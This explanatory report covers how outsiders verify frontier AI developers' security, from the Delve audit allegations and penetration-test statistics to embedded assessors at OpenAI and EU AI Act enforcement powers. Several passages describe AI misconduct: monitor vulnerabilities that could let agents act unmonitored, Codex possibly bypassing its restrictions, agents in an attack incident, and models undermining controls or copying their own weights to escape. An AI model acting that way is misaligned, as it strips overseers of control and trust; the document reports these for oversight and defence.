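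Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also says that similar wording comes from standard templates and that the pre-filled minutes are starting points for customers to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik accuses an attacker of stealing company data to run a smear campaign, but also admits that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automation that interacted with audits and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

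Both sides agree that Delve provided templates for meeting minutes and a draft report before the auditors did their testing, but they disagree about what the auditors did next. Honest audits of companies that use the same template could produce identical lists of controls, but not identical conclusions drafted in advance. The auditors' working papers could settle much of this disagreement, because they should record which samples each auditor examined and when. The repeat audits could also help if Delve or its customers published the results next to the original ones.

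The accusations were still unproven in the spring of 2026. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). That report, dated 9 April, mentions no ruling by a court or regulator. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the customers that announced they were moving to Delve's rivals. None of the three is a frontier developer, so the case matters to AI security mainly as a warning about relying on an audit report without knowing how the auditor worked.

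### When the audited company pays

The accuser's own account also shows that some buyers put speed ahead of accuracy. DeepDelver's employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. If this account is right, the low price should have made the customer doubt how much testing it would get.

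In most of these schemes, the audited company chooses and pays its assessor. The company usually wants a clean report quickly, and the people who will rely on the report have no say in who the assessor is. An assessor who demands more evidence or reports an embarrassing failure may lose the client to a less strict competitor. Even without bribery, an assessor can make the audit easier to pass by testing a smaller sample, accepting an explanation for an exception or leaving an awkward system out of scope, and each decision may look reasonable.

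Some incentives favour careful audits. A large accounting firm has a reputation and a licence to protect, and either could be worth more than one client. Customers can also refuse reports from firms they don't trust. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable for them, which would give customers a financial reason to be careful. But a customer who needs the product by a deadline may only want a document for its records.

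Some of the best experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors' reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that auditors under this system systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of emissions than an assessment of a network's security.

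Auditors can also be checked. The PCAOB, a government-supervised body, inspects audit firms' work on the accounts of US public companies. Its *2025 Inspection* (2026) of Deloitte examined part of each of 64 audits. The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 audits, for which the main check is periodic peer review by another accounting firm. Accreditation bodies supervise ISO certifiers and sit in on some of their audits. A frontier developer's customers could ask whether anyone had reviewed the particular audit they were relying on, but often no one would have.

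Mitch and colleagues considered several models for certifying AI developers. In one, developers would need approval under an AI extension of FedRAMP to sell to the government. In another, an industry consortium would certify its members, list them publicly and suspend those that fell short. They rated the first model's security as medium and the second's as medium-low, partly because a voluntary consortium might set easy standards to attract members. Both models would use third-party assessors. Only their strictest model, which the government would enforce, adds independent penetration tests by government teams.

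### Penetration tests

A certificate mostly reflects whether controls exist and people follow them, while a penetration test shows whether skilled people could get past them. The company and the testers first agree in writing on the targets, dates and permitted methods. The testers look for weaknesses, try to exploit them and report each route that worked. A typical commercial test takes a few weeks.

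A successful attack is strong evidence. If testers reach a file in the weight store using a stolen employee login, the company cannot reasonably claim that its controls stop such an attack. A failed attack is harder to interpret. Suppose each independent attempt has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a system. The chance that the system survives three attempts is

0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

A fairly weak system would therefore pass three tests in a row about half the time. If ten equally capable criminal groups then attacked it independently, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one would get in. The company would need 14 tests to bring the system's chance of passing them all below 5 per cent.

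A clean result still changes the odds, though not by much. A customer might think a system is equally likely to be weak, with each attack having a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, or strong, with each having a 1 per cent chance. After three failed attacks, the chance that the system is weak drops from 50 per cent to about 35 per cent, and after 14 it drops to about 5 per cent. These figures assume that every attempt is independent. Three tests by one team with the same tools may provide little more evidence than a single test, because a team that didn't understand a flaw in January will probably miss it again in March.

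The testers' skill and time limit which attackers a test can represent. RAND's example of an SL3 threat is ten experienced professionals working for several months. Three months of full-time work by ten people is roughly 4,800 hours, 24 times the 200-hour test that Delve reportedly offered. Testers can partly make up for this if the company gives them its source code and network plans, because they then need less time to explore. They still won't match a foreign intelligence service that can bribe a technician or already knows of an undisclosed flaw in the company's chips.

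The permitted targets matter just as much. Companies often forbid testers to attack suppliers' systems, break into buildings, approach employees or do anything that might interrupt the service. There are good reasons for these limits, but real attackers ignore them. A developer could pass a test of its public API while its backups remained open to a contractor. A useful summary would state what the testers were trying to reach, what they were not allowed to do, how long they had, and whether the company fixed and retested what they found.

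### Long simulations and CBEST

Red-team exercises are broader than ordinary penetration tests. The testers imitate a particular attacker, pursue a goal such as copying a protected file, and try to avoid detection. The exercise therefore tests the company's security staff as well as its technical defences.

The Bank of England introduced one of the best-known schemes, CBEST, in 2014 for banks and other important financial firms. Regulators ask a firm to take part, and the two sides agree which business services to test. A specialist company studies who is likely to attack the firm and how. Accredited testers then turn this research into scenarios and carry them out against the firm's live systems. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the security team responds as it would to a real intruder. If the testers get stuck, the group can give them help, such as a working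 login, so that they have time to test the inner defences too.

The process takes many months and ends with the firm and its supervisor agreeing on a repair plan. CBEST has no pass mark, and the Bank publishes only general findings, without naming firms. Customers therefore can't use CBEST to compare banks, but the supervisor receives detailed evidence on each one.

CBEST partly solves the payment problem. The firm still hires the testers, but the regulator helps set the scope and sees the results, so the firm can't withhold a bad report as MORSECORP could with its consultant's score. An AI developer's home government could ask for the same arrangement without publishing anything about the developer's network.

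A long exercise could also test whether an AI company would notice a theft of weights, which certificates barely cover. Testers could place a harmless file of a realistic size in the weight store and try to move it out over several weeks. If an alarm went off, its timing would show how much of the file had already left. The exercise is somewhat risky because the testers work on live systems and learn where the weaknesses are. The company can reduce the risk by using a dummy file and limiting who sees the report.

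### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. The company lists the systems people may attack and the methods they may use, and usually pays more for more serious flaws. Unlike a team hired for three weeks, a bounty stays open and can attract hundreds of people with different skills. Because the company pays only for flaws, researchers gain nothing by telling it that everything looks fine.

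OpenAI launched a bug bounty programme in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000 and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. That is more than many programmes offer, but a criminal who found a way to reach the model weights might be able to sell it for much more. Many researchers would report the flaw anyway, because they want to act legally or build a reputation, so the reward can be useful even if it is below the black-market price.

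Most bounty participants start from the public internet. They can test a login page or an API, but they can't legally bribe an employee, enter a data centre or search a research cluster they have no account for. Bounties therefore provide little evidence about security against insiders. And if a company says only that it received no serious submissions, a reader can't tell whether the system was secure or few people had looked. It would be more useful for the company to publish the number of active researchers, the systems open to them and the time it took to fix valid reports.

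AI companies also pay people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against the filters meant to block help with weapons, but this tests its deployment safeguards, not the protection of its model weights.

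## Independent assessors inside AI companies

Certificates and attack tests usually cover only the systems a company has chosen to show. In a newer approach, outside researchers known as embedded evaluators or embedded assessors spend weeks or months inside the company, where they can read internal documents, query unreleased models and talk to some of the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI announced agreements with its first four groups in November. The four groups' projects examine how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would catch bad behaviour, but none examines whether someone could steal the weights.

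### What a full audit would involve

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is much broader than anything a company has yet agreed to. The proposed audits would verify a company's claims and judge its practices in four areas: deliberate misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, information security (including theft of weights and sabotage of models), and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

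The proposal calls for auditing the whole company, because a finding that is right about one system can be misleading about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. In one of their examples, a company defends its public API well but leaves its weight storage and training systems exposed. An auditor who tested only the API would correctly report that it was secure, but a thief could still get in through the training systems. Auditors could also be misled if they examined a flagship model but never saw an internal version with fewer safeguards.

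To show how much a reader can rely on an audit, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents; some staff interviews | Most of the company's written statements | Finds glaring gaps, but not deliberate concealment |
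| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; past incidents; interviews across teams | That the parts it didn't sample resemble the parts it did | Finds negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Finds most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring or hardware |
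| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Finds even fairly small hidden training runs, but could miss a completely new way to cheat |

To check a claim about two-person approval, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly read the policy and accept the company's statement that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare a sample of accesses with the approvals and ask engineers how the rule works in practice. An AAL-3 auditor could watch accesses as they happened and look at any storage system, including any the company had not mentioned. At AAL-4, the company could not alter the access logs without leaving evidence.

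Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice and evaluators have already tried it. One small team can do the work for an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a limited review an audit, but it still gives outsiders more evidence than self-assessment.

Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon. These companies' models carry more risk, and at AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $1 million or more, but attach "very high uncertainty" to all their cost estimates.

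The upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on tools that are not ready. To rule out a secret training run, an AAL-3 auditor needs reliable records of how the company's chips were used, with cryptographic proof that nobody has changed them. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove which computations it ran, and physical tests for tampered chips. Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out a way for an evaluator to test a model while each side keeps its material private, but only on small systems that were not in production. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

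The levels describe access and effort, which only roughly indicate how many problems an audit would find. The experiment with deliberately flawed online shops, described earlier, measured what payment card scanners missed, but no comparable measurement exists yet for AI auditors. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted it. They wrote as individuals, and people who have negotiated for access know what to ask for, but their employers' interest is another reason to test the auditors independently.

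### Two investigations at OpenAI

Outsiders had worked inside OpenAI before the September promises. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated what the agents had done. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

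Three researchers had at most six days each on site to cover a test in which about 1,200 agents took part, or roughly 67 agents per person per day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The missing transcripts are a more basic problem, because an assessor can notice a gap only if they know roughly what the full record should contain.

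METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, and the laptops the researchers used never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass its restrictions and act with all the permissions of the employee using it.

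These findings are useful and would have been hard to obtain from outside the company. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, so that claim is still a self-attestation.

### The September promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised them "employee-level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If OpenAI took that literally, an assessor could investigate a question across different systems much as an employee would.

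OpenAI then published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under these principles, the company and the assessor agree on scope and access before testing starts. The assessor discloses its methods and conflicts of interest and controls its findings, while the company can protect sensitive information. The company also gets time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This delay is normal in security research, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but it needs a time limit or a company could delay publication indefinitely.

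Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Until then, its main written rule on outside assessment was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in limited cases. A Risk Report describes security, so such a review might discuss the protection of model weights. But the policy asks for reviewers with expertise in testing dangerous capabilities, which is little help in judging how well a storage system keeps intruders out.

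### The four agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four groups on 16 November. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research, which specialises in studying whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which develops tools for examining what happens inside a model.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | An important limit |
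|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Intermediate versions of the model, training records and monitoring records | One training run; a second project, on monitoring, still needed an agreed scope |
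| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own tools | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

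Apollo's project has the most explicit claims to test. It will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could and could not examine as an essential part of the agreement.

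METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. It can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns, as long as it stays within the chosen training run. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI admits that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

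OpenAI's arrangement has some features of AAL-2, such as on-site work and access to training records. But an AAL-2 auditor would also interview staff from several departments and review how the company makes decisions. Transluce's six-week project is closer in length to an AAL-1 assessment, though Transluce will see more internal material than AAL-1 requires. The four projects together still leave much of the company unexamined.

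### Where weight security fits

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. ITPro lists source code and monitoring systems among the material that assessors may receive. Both could be useful in a security audit, but assessors may not use them for one. An assessor checking whether training code gives a model incentives to deceive has no reason to look at who can open a backup of the weights.

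These projects partly cover weight theft when the possible thief is the model itself. Apollo might find a record of a model trying to copy its weights, since that would be a way to escape its developer's control. The Codex vulnerability that METR and Redwood found is also relevant, because an agent that can use all of an employee's permissions may be able to reach the weights if that employee can. Neither project tests what a bribed engineer, a cloud provider's technician or a criminal with a stolen login could do.

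The third-party security audits that OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework are separate from these projects, which is reasonable because the work needs different skills. Brundage and colleagues accept this kind of division if a lead auditor sees the security results and makes sure there are no gaps between the security work and the AI-specific work. Otherwise the behaviour specialists may assume that someone else has tested the boundary around the training systems, when the security firm may have tested only the public product.

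For Anthropic, the answer depends on what it and Faculty agree. In autumn 2026, no announced embedded assessment at either company gave outsiders evidence that two people approve each access to the model weights or that an intruder could not copy them.

### The dispute over publication

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for much more control over publication than their September statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed, according to one of Reuters' sources.

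The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who moves between rival companies could easily give away know-how by accident in conversation. But another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

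Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. The right to approve reports lets Anthropic block them, which a right to comment does not. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, could be working under these stricter terms if it counts as a new firm.

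OpenAI told Reuters that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also described its terms for outside testers, which is more openness about contracts than assessors usually get. However, METR and Redwood's test of the monitoring system did not follow the standard practice. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed that they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. The two organisations expected greater transparency in future.

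Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in technology, but their effect depends on who decides what is confidential. If the company decides, it could call facts confidential only because they are embarrassing.

The report on the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to judge editing from outside. OpenAI removed non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. The two assessors said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.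 This suggests that a company can influence a report without demanding changes, because assessors may want access again.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

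OpenAI's November agreements meet some of these demands. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material from them, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any missing evidence affects its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms, and adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

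The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. OpenAI will give Transluce at least one such model to study. If Transluce found a serious problem in it, the board committee would learn the details but the public would not, even though employees might already be using the model on internal systems. Keeping an unreleased model's abilities secret for a few months may be justified, but a rule that let assessors publish after release, or after a fixed period, would protect the same secret and still let the public eventually learn the results.

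### How independent the assessors are

Money is the easiest influence to disclose. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. Brundage and colleagues want fees that never depend on the result, and at AAL-3 they want the money to come from someone other than the audited company. The Gujarat pollution experiment described earlier supports that idea. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor may soften its findings to keep its access, even if its fee is guaranteed. An unpaid assessor has the same problem if it needs the company's permission to return.

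Goodfire's position is different because its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI improve its models. That may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would then be assessing training that it had helped to correct. thezvi thinks the project resembles contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its work should still be treated as expert help unless someone who had no part in the corrections checks the results.

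Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An assessor that worked only for frontier developers, and charged each the same, would need at least seven clients to keep every one below 15 per cent. If working for one developer barred the whole organisation from working for its rivals, the assessor could have only one such client at a time. A ban that covered only the individuals on site would protect secrets with much less damage to the assessor's independence. It would also let the assessor compare companies, one of the main benefits Brundage and colleagues expect from outside audits.

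OpenAI chose its four assessors, as Anthropic chose Faculty. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is necessary, but a company can screen people for security without choosing the organisation that judges it. A regulator could choose the organisation from a list of accredited assessors, and the company could object to an individual in writing, with reasons.

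The limits on scope are harder to defend as security measures. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI restricts Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. That check would also matter most for security, since an assessor could compare OpenAI's published list of controls on its model weights with the live systems.

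Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is one of the best safeguards in the agreements because it makes refusals public. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

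The assessors' own descriptions show that the November programme does not give them the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

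That rule is particularly unhelpful for finding security failures. The person who knows that engineers routinely bypass an approval step may be a junior administrator whom nobody thought to put on the list, and who would not want management to hear about the conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, and a formal confirmation would give outsiders a written statement to hold the company to, but it also means that some of Apollo's published evidence would again be OpenAI's own statements.

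Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, so their account needs some caution. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

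OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI gave this limited access voluntarily, and a first attempt can fairly be judged partly by what follows. But the limits may already affect what the assessors can find. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

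### Too few people with the right skills

Even a company willing to allow a full audit would have trouble finding auditors. Brundage and colleagues say the pool of technical experts in frontier AI is small, and many of these experts own shares in the companies they would assess. Excluding every shareholder could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose that the lead auditor must hold no shares in the audited company, while other team members must disclose theirs. Recent employees could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction.

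Security has a larger supply of professionals, including penetration testers who regularly attack banks and cloud companies. Few of them also understand how a training cluster works, including where it writes checkpoints, which research tools need full access to the weights, and how much data normally leaves the system. A good penetration tester without this knowledge might secure the main weight store and never learn that a debugging tool keeps another copy. An AI researcher might know about the copy but not know how a state intelligence service would reach it.

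For now, mixed teams are the practical option. A security firm could supply the attackers and an AI organisation the people who know the infrastructure, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. The two groups would need time together on site to learn enough from each other to ask the right questions. Companies could help by letting experienced engineers train auditors, though an engineer who designed a company's defences should not help assess them.

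## Legal duties to report security and submit to audit

OpenAI's outside assessors see only what the company agrees to show them, but a regulator can demand evidence that a company would rather keep private. The European Union began doing so in August 2026. US states rely more on requiring developers to publish descriptions of their security, and can penalise false ones.

### The EU's cybersecurity duty

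Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on providers of those "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to test their models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure.

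Article 55 doesn't define "adequate", name any attackers or list any controls. A company can show compliance by following an approved code of practice until a European technical standard is available. A company that follows neither has to satisfy the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its own approach is adequate. Article 55 doesn't require an outside security audit before a company releases a model.

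The scope of the duty is also open to dispute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that the duty does not cover an unreleased checkpoint. The Commission could reply that the checkpoint is an early copy of a model the company later sells.

Companies' legal duty to secure their models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced. Until then, the Commission couldn't fine companies for neglecting the duty.

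### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Under its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), each signatory sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Anthropic's published ASL-3 standard excludes insiders who can reach the weights, so a company with a similar standard may have to describe protections to the AI Office that it doesn't promise to the public.

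The Code then lists controls, including encryption of stored weights, limits on who can access them, background checks, and a register of every device and location that holds a copy. The register should help companies find forgotten checkpoints. A signatory can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

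Signatories also accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. In principle, a better defence at one company therefore raises the standard for all of them. But companies keep much of their security secret, so the AI Office may be the only body able to compare them.

Under the Code's main rule on outside review, independent evaluators must test a model unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. These tests need not examine how the company stores its weights. The Code's security measures include independent security reviews and red-teaming, but the Code doesn't require every signatory to undergo a full outside security audit each year.

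Companies send their safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office through a confidential system that the European Commission runs. Under the Code, they publish summaries only where that helps assess or reduce systemic risk. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights, within five days of becoming aware of it.

The Code also requires companies to say who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Separating ownership from assurance means that someone other than the person who runs the access controls also reports on whether they work. Both people may still be company employees, as with SWIFT's internal assessors.

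### Demanding documents, access and money

The European Commission can start by sending a company a written request for information. Under *Article 91*, the company "shall supply the information requested". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

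The reply is still a self-report, but it is more useful than a company's security page because the Commission chooses the questions, so the company can't simply leave out an awkward subject.

If the reply isn't enough to judge compliance, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules, and it entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that employees have. Altman promised outside assessors similar access, but a company can be fined for refusing the Commission.

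The Commission also chooses the experts. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object in writing but has no veto. These rules address the independence problems of the agreements in the previous section, but they could also count against the few groups that have learned how AI companies work by contracting with them.

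The Commission can require a company to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This stops the company from learning what the evaluators are testing and adjusting its model in response. But the activity of anyone who stole an evaluator's login could also go unrecorded, and the company would no longer have a complete record of who had accessed the weights. If the evaluation involves weights, an independent party could keep the log instead.

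These powers suit tests of a model's behaviour better than security inspections. An evaluation can examine compliance with any of the Act's duties, including cybersecurity, but inspecting the security of model weights would also require access to approval records and backup systems, and interviews with staff. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems (the products built on models). The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't include an equivalent power.

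The European Commission's *Article 93* has a related gap. One clause lets the Commission ask a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documents and legal representatives, but that clause omits Article 55. The Commission could seek better security by asking for measures to reduce risk if an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It could also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If a company offers improvements during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

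According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the cybersecurity duty, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access.

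Before the Commission can fine a company, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. It normally has five years from the violation to impose a penalty. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents AI providers in their dealings with the regulator, gives the date as 24 August. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests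 from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also reported the requests that day.

Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which is too late. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq may have used the date of her post.

The number of companies is less clear. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had received questions about copyright alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the security questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Euractiv's figure was therefore probably the total for both sets of questions. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that Chinese companies had also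 received requests. She had earlier said that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

The security questions covered cybersecurity and physical protection. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' security recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

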